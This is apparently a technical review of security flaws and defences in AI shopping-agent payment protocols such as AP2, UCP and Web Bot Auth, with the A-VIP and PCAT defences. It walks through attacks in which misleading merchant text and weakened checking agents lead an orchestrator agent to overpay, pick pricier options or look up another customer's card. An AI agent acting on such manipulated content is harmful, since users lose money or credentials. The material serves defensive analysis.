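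1. A user asks for one camera for at most $50 and will be absent when the agent pays. The orchestrator is a team of agents. One of them compares each draft mandate with the request and must raise an alarm if the amount is too high or a restriction is missing.
2. A software update changes that agent's instructions. It now accepts differences that the surrounding information seems to justify.
3. The merchant's catalogue states that a $50 purchase may need authorisation for up to $80, and that the payee will be known at checkout.
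4. The merchant's pricing tool returns a range of $50 to $80 and no payee. The orchestrator's software copies the range into the open payment mandate and, with no payee to copy, leaves out that restriction.
5. The checking agent accepts the merchant's explanation. The approval screen describes a camera expected to cost $50, with an $80 ceiling and an open choice of payee to give some room at checkout. The user approves.
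6. The merchant charges $80 for the same camera, and the orchestrator signs the closed mandates.

Every signature is valid, the hashes match and $80 is within the approved range, but the user pays 60% more than the limit they gave. The mandate's $50 minimum also excludes most of the prices they asked for. If the orchestrator found the camera elsewhere for $45, a verifier would have to reject the order.

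The user saw the $80 and agreed to it, but the screen presented a change to their instructions as a technical detail, and the agent that should have warned them did not. The example is weaker because the researchers assumed this approval and did not test how many shoppers would give it. In a dispute, the merchant would have signed proof that the user accepted $80.

The attack needs all three failures: the weakened check, the misleading catalogue and the tool result that goes straight into the mandate. Aviv and colleagues propose a fix for each. Ordinary code, not a language model, should enforce the rule about raising an alarm. Merchants' text should be able to state a price but never raise a limit or remove a restriction. The trusted surface should show the exact maximum, state plainly when any payee is allowed, and refuse a maximum above the user's limit.

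That last check requires the trusted surface to have the $50 limit the user stated. In AP2, the orchestrator drafts the mandate and sends it to the surface, so the surface might receive the limit only from the agent it is supposed to check. The simplest solution is for the user to enter the limit directly on the trusted surface.

### Binding the lookup and the cart

Louck and colleagues propose a defence called A-VIP (AP2 Verified-Intent Protection). It compares the agent's actions with records that a merchant's text cannot change, and mostly avoids judging whether that text is honest.

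The orchestrator no longer specifies whose payment methods to look up. It sends the credential provider only a session identifier, and the provider uses the login record to identify the customer. The provider then returns a single-use token that is valid for one merchant and one order and expires after at most five minutes. A merchant can still get the model to try to look up another customer's card, but the request has no field for naming that customer.

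The researchers acknowledge that a simpler rule, under which the provider refuses any account that does not match the session, would also stop the leak. But the token also prevents a merchant from using the permission for another order. The researchers checked the design with a program that tries every sequence of steps in a small model of the system, with three users, two sessions and three merchants, and found no way to break the rules. This is good evidence for the design, but the check assumes that the signatures are sound and cannot find mistakes in a company's own code.

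For the cart, the record is the listing. The orchestrator's software saves each item, price and currency when it displays the products. It accepts the signed cart only if every line matches the saved listing, the quantities do not exceed the request and the total is correct:

total = Σ (quantity × displayed price)

If the traveller saw flights for $300 and a hotel at $120 a night, a two-night trip should total $540. A-VIP rejects a cart that adds $40 of unrequested insurance, however persuasively the seller explained it. It also rejects any payee other than the merchant who displayed the product. In the study, these checks caught all seven kinds of altered cart and took a fraction of a millisecond.

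According to the A-VIP paper, the bindings never reject an honest purchase. For the cart, the evidence is the logic of the checks and 68 carts that matched their listings. Travel would be a harder test because fares change within minutes and some hotels add a local tax at checkout. A-VIP accepts taxes and fees that the merchant displayed or the user authorised, but it would stop an honest booking if the fare had risen since the traveller saw it. The orchestrator would then have to display the new price and ask again, which is reasonable but adds a step to the booking.

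The defence also relies on an uncompromised orchestrator to save the listing correctly, while AP2 treats every agent as a potential attacker. Keeping the software that saves the listing separate from the language model prevents misleading text from altering the record, but the comparison offers no protection if an attacker controls the whole orchestrator.

A-VIP is also harder to adopt than the researchers suggest. Their plan for introducing the tokens requires each merchant to pass an onboarding step, even though they list "no merchant re-onboarding" among the requirements that A-VIP meets. Until a merchant completes that step, its customers remain exposed to the lookup attack. Google has accepted the researchers' report of that attack as a moderate-severity bug and assigned an engineer to it.

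### Asking the user about the choice

The cart check cannot stop the choice attack, because the cart is correct. Suppose the hotel falsely reports that its $90 rooms are full, and the orchestrator books one at $120. The listing and the cart both show $120, and the total is correct. Louck and colleagues ran their binding checks on 68 carts from successful choice attacks, and all 68 passed. Some attacks that use commands also produce a consistent cart, such as when an instruction makes the agent choose a different product from the listing.

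The remaining clue is the price. A-VIP finds the cheapest product that meets the request and asks the user to confirm anything more expensive. This check inevitably flagged all 68 carts, because every promoted product cost more than the alternative. An attacker who promoted a product at the lowest price would not trigger it.

A-VIP can ask for confirmation even when a purchase is honest. In 24 test requests written so that the more expensive product was the right answer, it asked every time for the 16 that gave no budget and never for the eight that did. The proportion of real customers who would face the extra question depends on how often they want something better than the cheapest option but don't state a budget.

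The researchers argue that a budget removes the unnecessary questions without reducing protection. That is true only if the sole concern is overspending the budget. If a false claim moves the orchestrator from a $480 trip to a $540 one, the price is still within the traveller's $600 limit, so A-VIP does not ask and the traveller loses $60 even with every check in place. A budget close to the expected price would reduce the possible loss, but few people know the right price before they have searched.

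Finding the cheapest suitable product is itself a problem. If the software accepts the claim that the $90 rooms are full, the $120 room becomes the cheapest option and the user sees no question. The comparison therefore has to ignore the merchant's descriptions and use only data such as price, dates and room type, although the hotel may control that data too.

The content of the approval request also matters. A user who is present already sees an approval screen, so a second button asking them to confirm $540 adds little. They need to see that a $480 trip was available and that the orchestrator passed it over because the hotel said the room was full, so that they can call the hotel to check.

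## Verification at the boundaries and its limits

An orchestrator reads dozens of messages for a single booking, so it needs software to check them. Louck built a gateway for this called PCAT (Protocol-level Commerce Agent Trust). It inspects the web requests and responses that pass between the agents and the commerce services, and forwards or blocks each one. An operator can install it without changing a platform's source code.

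### Five checks in one gateway

PCAT requires a digital signature on every answer from a registered marketplace or registry, and blocks any answer without a valid one. The operator can't switch this check on alone, because the registry must first start signing its answers.

A request that names a payment account or claims a user's identity must include a proof signed with the key of a decentralised identifier. PCAT fetches the identifier's document, verifies the proof and checks that the identifier is allowed to use the account.

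PCAT has three smaller rules that make the channels safer. It rejects requests that another website sends through a user's browser without a valid token. It also rejects login links that lead to an unapproved site. If it finds a credential in a web address, it only issues a warning.

For payments, PCAT checks and updates a budget or token in one uninterrupted step. It returns the money to the budget if the record-keeping that follows fails.

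Sensitive tool calls, such as completing a checkout, need an identity token that the operator has registered for that tool. The token is a fixed secret, so anyone who copies it can use it. It travels in a header, though, so ordinary URL logs would not contain it. The check works only for tools that agents reach over the web. A tool server that runs as a local program needs protection from the operating system instead.

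All five checks work only if nobody can bypass the gateway. If the merchant's server still accepts direct connections, a stranger can call its checkout tools as before.

### How the gateway verifies a registry's answer

The registry holds a private key, and PCAT has the matching public key. In outline, verification takes seven steps:

1. The registry computes the hash of its answer *b*, *h* = SHA-256(*b*).
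2. It writes a short record *p* containing *h*, the time *t* and a single-use nonce *n*.
3. It signs *p* and sends the answer with *t*, *n* and the signature *s*.
4. PCAT hashes the answer it received and rebuilds *p* from that hash, *t* and *n*.
5. It verifies *s* against the rebuilt record with the registry's public key. A change to the answer, the time or the nonce makes this step fail.
6. It checks that *t* falls within a 30-second window and that *n* is not among the nonces it has recently accepted.
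7. It stores *n* and forwards the answer.

The nonce prevents anyone from replaying a genuine answer during the 30 seconds that its timestamp is valid. The timestamp lets PCAT discard nonces after that window instead of storing them forever. Because the window is short, a registry whose clock is a minute wrong will have its genuine answers blocked.

The signed record has no field for the question, so a fresh, genuine answer about one agent would also pass as the answer to a question about another. The orchestrator's software can catch this by comparing the agent named in the answer with the one it asked about, or the registry could add a hash of the request to the record.

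### What the tests measured

Louck ran attacks from the study against the platforms' weaknesses with and without PCAT.

| Check | Attack | Success without PCAT | Success with PCAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed registry answers | False marketplace entry; false network address | 100% | 0% |
| Verified payment address | Address from a rogue server | 100% | 0%, with an identity resolver |
| Safer channels | Request from another website; redirected login | 100% | 0% |
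| Safer channels | Secret in a web address | 100% | Warning only |
| Atomic payment state | One payment token used twice by two processes | 30–57%, or 100% with synchronised requests | 0% |
| Authorised tool calls | Checkout without a login; credential request from the wrong caller | 100% | 0% |

Most of these zeros come from a few cases. For the marketplace, Louck tried one unsigned answer, which PCAT blocked, and one signed answer, which it let through. For payment addresses, PCAT blocked six invalid requests, including one with a revoked identifier and one with an outdated key, and accepted one valid request. These results show that the rules work as written, but they provide little evidence of whether the rules would stop an attacker who looks for a way around them.

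The payment tests were larger. There were no double payments in 200 trials, or in another 200 with four copies of PCAT sharing one database.

PCAT also let through all 10,000 harmless requests in a test of false alarms, so the 95% confidence interval for its false alarm rate is 0% to 0.04%. Louck sent 1,000 requests of each of ten kinds, such as ordinary page requests, form submissions and authorised tool calls, but none was a signed registry answer or a payment address with an identity proof. The test therefore did not cover the two checks most likely to block honest business, for example after a seller changes its key.

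These checks add little delay. Verifying a signature took a median of 0.21 milliseconds on a laptop, and checking a tool call took 0.08 milliseconds. With 1 to 100 agents connected, PCAT handled 5,100 to 5,500 requests a second. The times exclude network delays, including the web request that fetches an identifier's document, which will usually take much longer than the signature check.

Louck's internal reviews of PCAT found more than ten bugs, including one that allowed replay of signed answers. Louck fixed them and recommends an outside review before anyone deploys the software.

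### Fourteen findings out of reach

Fourteen of the 33 findings are in places that the gateway's traffic does not pass through, such as key files, internal logs and the code that loads certificates. Matching Louck's list of findings against the published tests gives these counts:

| Root cause | Findings | Out of reach | Tested and blocked | Warning only | In reach but not tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
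| Unverified registry content | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Unverified payment destination | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Exposed credentials | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Separate check and update | 9 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Unenforced permissions | 13 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Combined attack | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 33 | 14 | 10 | 1 | 8 |

Louck's main result is that PCAT reduces attack success to zero in four of the five structural classes, but this covers only the attacks Louck tested within the gateway's reach. In the largest class, unenforced permissions, eight of the thirteen findings are beyond the gateway's reach. They include AP2's unenforced limits on who may be paid and its failure to check for revoked tokens, both of which can cost a traveller money. Louck says the repairs for all fourteen flaws are well understood, but somebody has to make each repair in the software that contains the flaw.

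"In reach" may be too strong a description of the eight untested findings. One is a missing limit on request size, and none of PCAT's five checks measures request size.

The address check has another gap. If no identity resolver (the service that fetches identifiers' documents) is running, PCAT logs the request and allows it. Louck counts similar behaviour as a flaw in the certificate check of AP2's sample software. PCAT at least leaves a record, but an operator who never reads the log gets no protection. A safer default would be to block payments to new accounts until a resolver is running.

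### Where the trust goes

Once the orchestrator requires signatures, it has to trust whoever holds the private keys and whoever says which key belongs to which company, rather than every relay that handles a message.

Under UCP, AP2's companion standard for shops, merchants publish their public keys in a profile on their own website. Google's *Create a UCP profile* (2026) gives an example. Anyone who takes over the website can publish a different key, and the same is true of the web-hosted identifiers that PCAT uses. Visa and Mastercard instead keep directories of the shopping agents registered with them, so a merchant relies on the card network's judgement about which agents to register.

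A stolen key is the most obvious danger. PCAT's proof that nobody can forge a registry's answer assumes that the key is safe. How long the thief can use the key depends on how quickly the owner notices and how long others keep a copy of the public key:

time at risk = time until the owner removes the key + time until the last stored copy expires

*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) defines Web Bot Auth, a way for agents to sign web requests. The draft has no revocation mechanism, so the only remedy for a stolen key is to remove it from the published directory. The directory in the draft's example allows others to store keys for 24 hours. If an owner removes a stolen key six hours after the theft, some merchants could accept it for up to 30 hours after the theft. PCAT shortens the period after removal by fetching an identifier's document when a request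 arrives, but this adds delay and fails whenever the document's host is offline.

UCP's *Message Signatures* recommends replacing keys every 90 days. In a routine change, the old key stays valid for at least seven days to avoid disruption. After a theft, the owner should remove the key immediately and everyone should reject all signatures made with it, including honest ones from before the theft. Because a thief can write any date in a signature, only an independent dated copy can show which signatures came before the theft.

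Louck mentions two ways to avoid depending on one key. One is countersigning, where both the publisher of an agent card and the registry must sign it, so a thief needs both keys. But this adds almost nothing if the registry automatically countersigns any card with the publisher's signature, because a thief who has the publisher's key then gets the registry's signature too. The registry has to check something else first, such as by confirming a new payment account through a contact it already knows.

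The other is a transparency log, a public list to which the operator can add entries but from which it cannot remove any undetected. The log hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until one value, the root, is left. To prove that a card is in a log of about a million entries (2²⁰), the operator supplies 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. Anyone can combine them with the card's own hash and compare the result with the signed root. Readers also need to compare roots, or a dishonest operator could show one log to the traveller and another to everyone else.

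The real travel agency can check a log to find a card that somebody else published under its name, but the log doesn't stop the false card. A payment can finish in seconds, so the log would help more if a changed payment account took effect only after a day or two. Web browsers already rely on similar logs for website certificates. For AI software, Louck cites McCann's *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026), which concerns package registries.

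*TessPay* (Goenka, Pathak and Asthana, 2026) proposes a related arrangement for agents, in which a registry keeps each agent's full card in an ordinary database and stores the card's hash and owner on a blockchain. An orchestrator can then detect when the database's operator has changed a card without the owner's involvement, but it cannot detect a card that was false from the start.

### Proving the agent to the merchant

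Much of the industry's work on signatures helps merchants identify who is visiting their shops. Under Web Bot Auth, the agent signs its request and includes the address where it publishes its keys. The merchant fetches the key and verifies the signature. Meunier and Major state that a valid signature shows only that someone with a key from that address signed the covered parts of the request. It does not establish who runs the agent, whether the agent is harmless or whether anyone authorised the request.

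Under the September 2026 draft, a signature must cover only the merchant's host name and the agent's key address. The draft recommends that the signature expire within 24 hours. Until it expires, anyone who copies it can attach it to a different request to the same merchant, including an order. For a narrower signature, the draft recommends that agents also cover the page and method. Covering the body requires a separate hash. The draft adds no requirement for a nonce.

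Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, introduced in October 2025, builds on the same method. Visa's *Trusted Agent Protocol* (2025) lists three questions for the merchant: whether the agent is legitimate, whether it acts for a particular authenticated user, and whether it carries valid instructions to buy. Each signature is valid only once, for one page on one merchant's site. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* describes checking that signature as the merchant's main task.

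Cloudflare, a company that handles web traffic for many shops, can do the checking for them. Lohe and Allen, in *Securing agentic commerce*, list its steps for agents registered with Visa or Mastercard:

1. Find the signature and the description of what it covers.
2. Look up the agent's public key in the card network's directory, or use a stored copy.
3. Check that the current time is between the signature's creation and expiry.
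4. Check that nobody has recently used the same nonce.
5. Check the tag that says whether the agent is browsing or paying.
6. Rebuild the signed text from the request.
7. Verify the signature with the public key.

The signature in their example browsing request covers the site and the page and expires after an hour. It carries the general Web Bot Auth tag, but the written steps call for a separate browsing tag, so a request copied from the example might fail step 5. For payments, Mastercard also tells merchants to check a signature on the payment data, along with its nonce and a hash of the credential.

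Lohe and Allen also describe a planned setting that would let registered agents past a shop's other bot defences. This is convenient for honest customers, but a registered agent keeps its valid key even after reading a misleading page. Shops should therefore keep limits on what any agent may order, registered or not.

These schemes are still being introduced. medianet's *Visa erweitert „Agentic Ready“-Programm auf Händler, Acquirer und Zahlungsdienstleister* (2026) reported in November that Visa was extending a European test programme from banks to merchants and payment firms. More than 85 companies had joined, and one aim of the programme was to learn how to recognise trustworthy agents.

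### Proving the merchant's content to the agent

All three of Visa's questions concern the agent and its user. When the traveller's orchestrator visits a hotel's website, the hotel can verify the orchestrator, but this check gives the orchestrator no information about the hotel. The orchestrator could present valid credentials to a fake travel agency and then accept what the agency wrote as true.

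UCP covers the other direction too, with signatures that merchants put on their responses.

| Signature | Who signs | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth request, minimum | The agent | The merchant's host name or the full web address; the agent's key address; creation and expiry times |
| UCP request that places or changes an order | The platform behind the agent | The method, host, path and body, and an identifier that prevents duplicate orders |
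| UCP response | The merchant | The response's status code and body |

UCP accepts a Web Bot Auth signature only if it also covers everything UCP requires a request signature to cover, so a signature that meets only Web Bot Auth's minimum requirements is rejected. The UCP text follows an earlier draft of Web Bot Auth and still recommends including a nonce, but the September draft of Web Bot Auth no longer does.

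A signed response lets the orchestrator confirm that an offer came from the holder of the merchant's key and that no relay changed it. The response body, unlike a signed agent card, has no canonical form, so relays must pass it on exactly as received. UCP's list of what a response signature covers does not include the request, and PCAT's registry signature does not cover it either. A hotel's signed reply about Friday could therefore pass as its reply about Saturday unless the body states the date and the software checks it.

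A signed response can also be out of date by the time the orchestrator pays. *A Decision-Centered Reference Architecture for Trustworthy Agentic Commerce* proposes that merchants record the facts behind each decision, such as price, stock and spending authority, and compare them with current data just before acting. In seven made-up cases, the software allowed an action, then blocked it when one of the facts changed, until it had made a new decision. When the researcher switched off individual safeguards, the expected errors returned. The check depends on the merchant's own database being right, so it can protect the traveller from an outdated price but not from a listing for a room that doesn't exist.

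### Limits that work on false content

Some controls protect the traveller even if everything the orchestrator read was false. An allowlist is the simplest. Ordinary software, outside the language model, pays only if

payee ∈ *A*, amount ≤ *m* and amount + already spent ≤ *B*,

where *A* is the list of permitted accounts, *m* the limit for one payment and *B* the total budget. Louck did not measure how many honest purchases an allowlist would block, which probably depends on how often the user buys from somebody new.

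A shopper who often pays unfamiliar accounts could set a lower limit for them. For example, the software might pay up to $600 without asking when the seller is a hotel chain the shopper has used before, but only up to $50 when the seller is new. A thief could still take $50, and several thieves could each take $50 unless all new sellers share one budget.

Above the lower limit, the software can ask the user. The question is worth asking if

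*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance of fraud, *d* the chance that the user notices it, *L* the loss and *c* the cost of the interruption. Suppose one payment in 500 to an unfamiliar account is fraudulent and the user notices half of these. A question about the $540 trip then saves $0.54 on average, which may justify a few seconds of attention. For a $5 purchase it saves half a cent, and users who see many such questions will probably stop reading them.

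Louck recommends showing the user the payment destination. An account number or wallet address means nothing to most people, so the user needs the account holder's name from a source the seller does not control. Banks in Britain and the euro area already compare the payee's name with the name on the account for many transfers. Crypto wallets usually have no register of holders' names to check against.

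In Goenka and colleagues' design, the agent has no payment keys. It negotiates, while a separate system holds the money in escrow and releases it after receiving proof that the seller did the work. This prevents a misled agent from emptying an account. How well it protects the traveller depends on the proof. Their example of proof for a shop is an order receipt, but a fake hotel can issue a receipt too. Holding the money until check-in would protect the traveller better, but small hotels would have to wait longer to be paid.

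### Planning before reading

An orchestrator can also plan its actions before it reads any untrusted text. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, the best-known design of this kind. One language model reads only the user's request and writes a short program. Another model, which has no tools, extracts values such as prices and dates from untrusted text. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and checks a policy before every tool call.

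For the trip, the program might fetch offers, discard those above $600, choose the cheapest and pay the account the payment service has verified for that seller. A hotel's description can change the price the program compares, but it cannot add a step that buys insurance. If a payment address came from a listing, the interpreter records its source and the policy can reject it.

On AgentDojo, a set of office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77%, compared with 84% for a system without the defence. In the original tests, it also used nearly three times as many tokens. Louck notes that none of AgentDojo's scenarios involves a payment protocol, so the results for shopping could be different. Somebody also has to write the policies, and a policy that allows payment to any address would not stop a payment to an attacker.

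Costa and colleagues developed a similar approach in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). Their system labels data by how trustworthy and confidential it is, and applies fixed rules about which actions may use it. A rule could keep the traveller's passport number out of any message to a seller that doesn't need it.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the idea to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner writes every permitted branch in advance, and the resulting agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. The researchers found that misleading content could still push the agent onto the wrong branch of a valid plan. Shopping agents have the same problem. For example, if a hotel falsely claimed to be full, the agent could follow the plan's branch for booking a more expensive hotel.

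### A check for each boundary

The table lists the checks that fit each of the six boundaries of the $600 trip. It includes the session and cart checks from the mandate research and assumes the parties have installed every check correctly.

| Boundary | Check that fits | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| User and orchestrator | The user enters the limit and approves the order on a trusted surface, and ordinary code compares the two | A false reason for choosing an offer within the limit; a thief with the unlocked phone |
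| User and service agent | The seller signs the order with a key published on its own domain | A fraudulent seller with its own domain and key; a seller that never delivers |
| User and platform | The login session determines whose payment methods the agent may use, and each credential works for one order | A stolen session; a mistake or fraud by the payment firm |
| Orchestrator and service agent | The seller signs its reply and ties it to the request; an allowlist and cap restrict payment; the orchestrator plans before it reads offers | False prices, descriptions and availability, with losses up to the cap |
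| Orchestrator and platform | The registry signs its answers with a timestamp and nonce; each tool has a list of permitted callers; the payment service checks and updates each token in one step | A dishonest registry; a stolen key until stored copies expire; honest sellers missing from the results |
| Service agent and platform | The provider proves control of its domain and payment account; the registry countersigns or logs changes; the payment service checks who may request a charge | A dishonest company registered under its own name; a false entry that nobody notices in the log |
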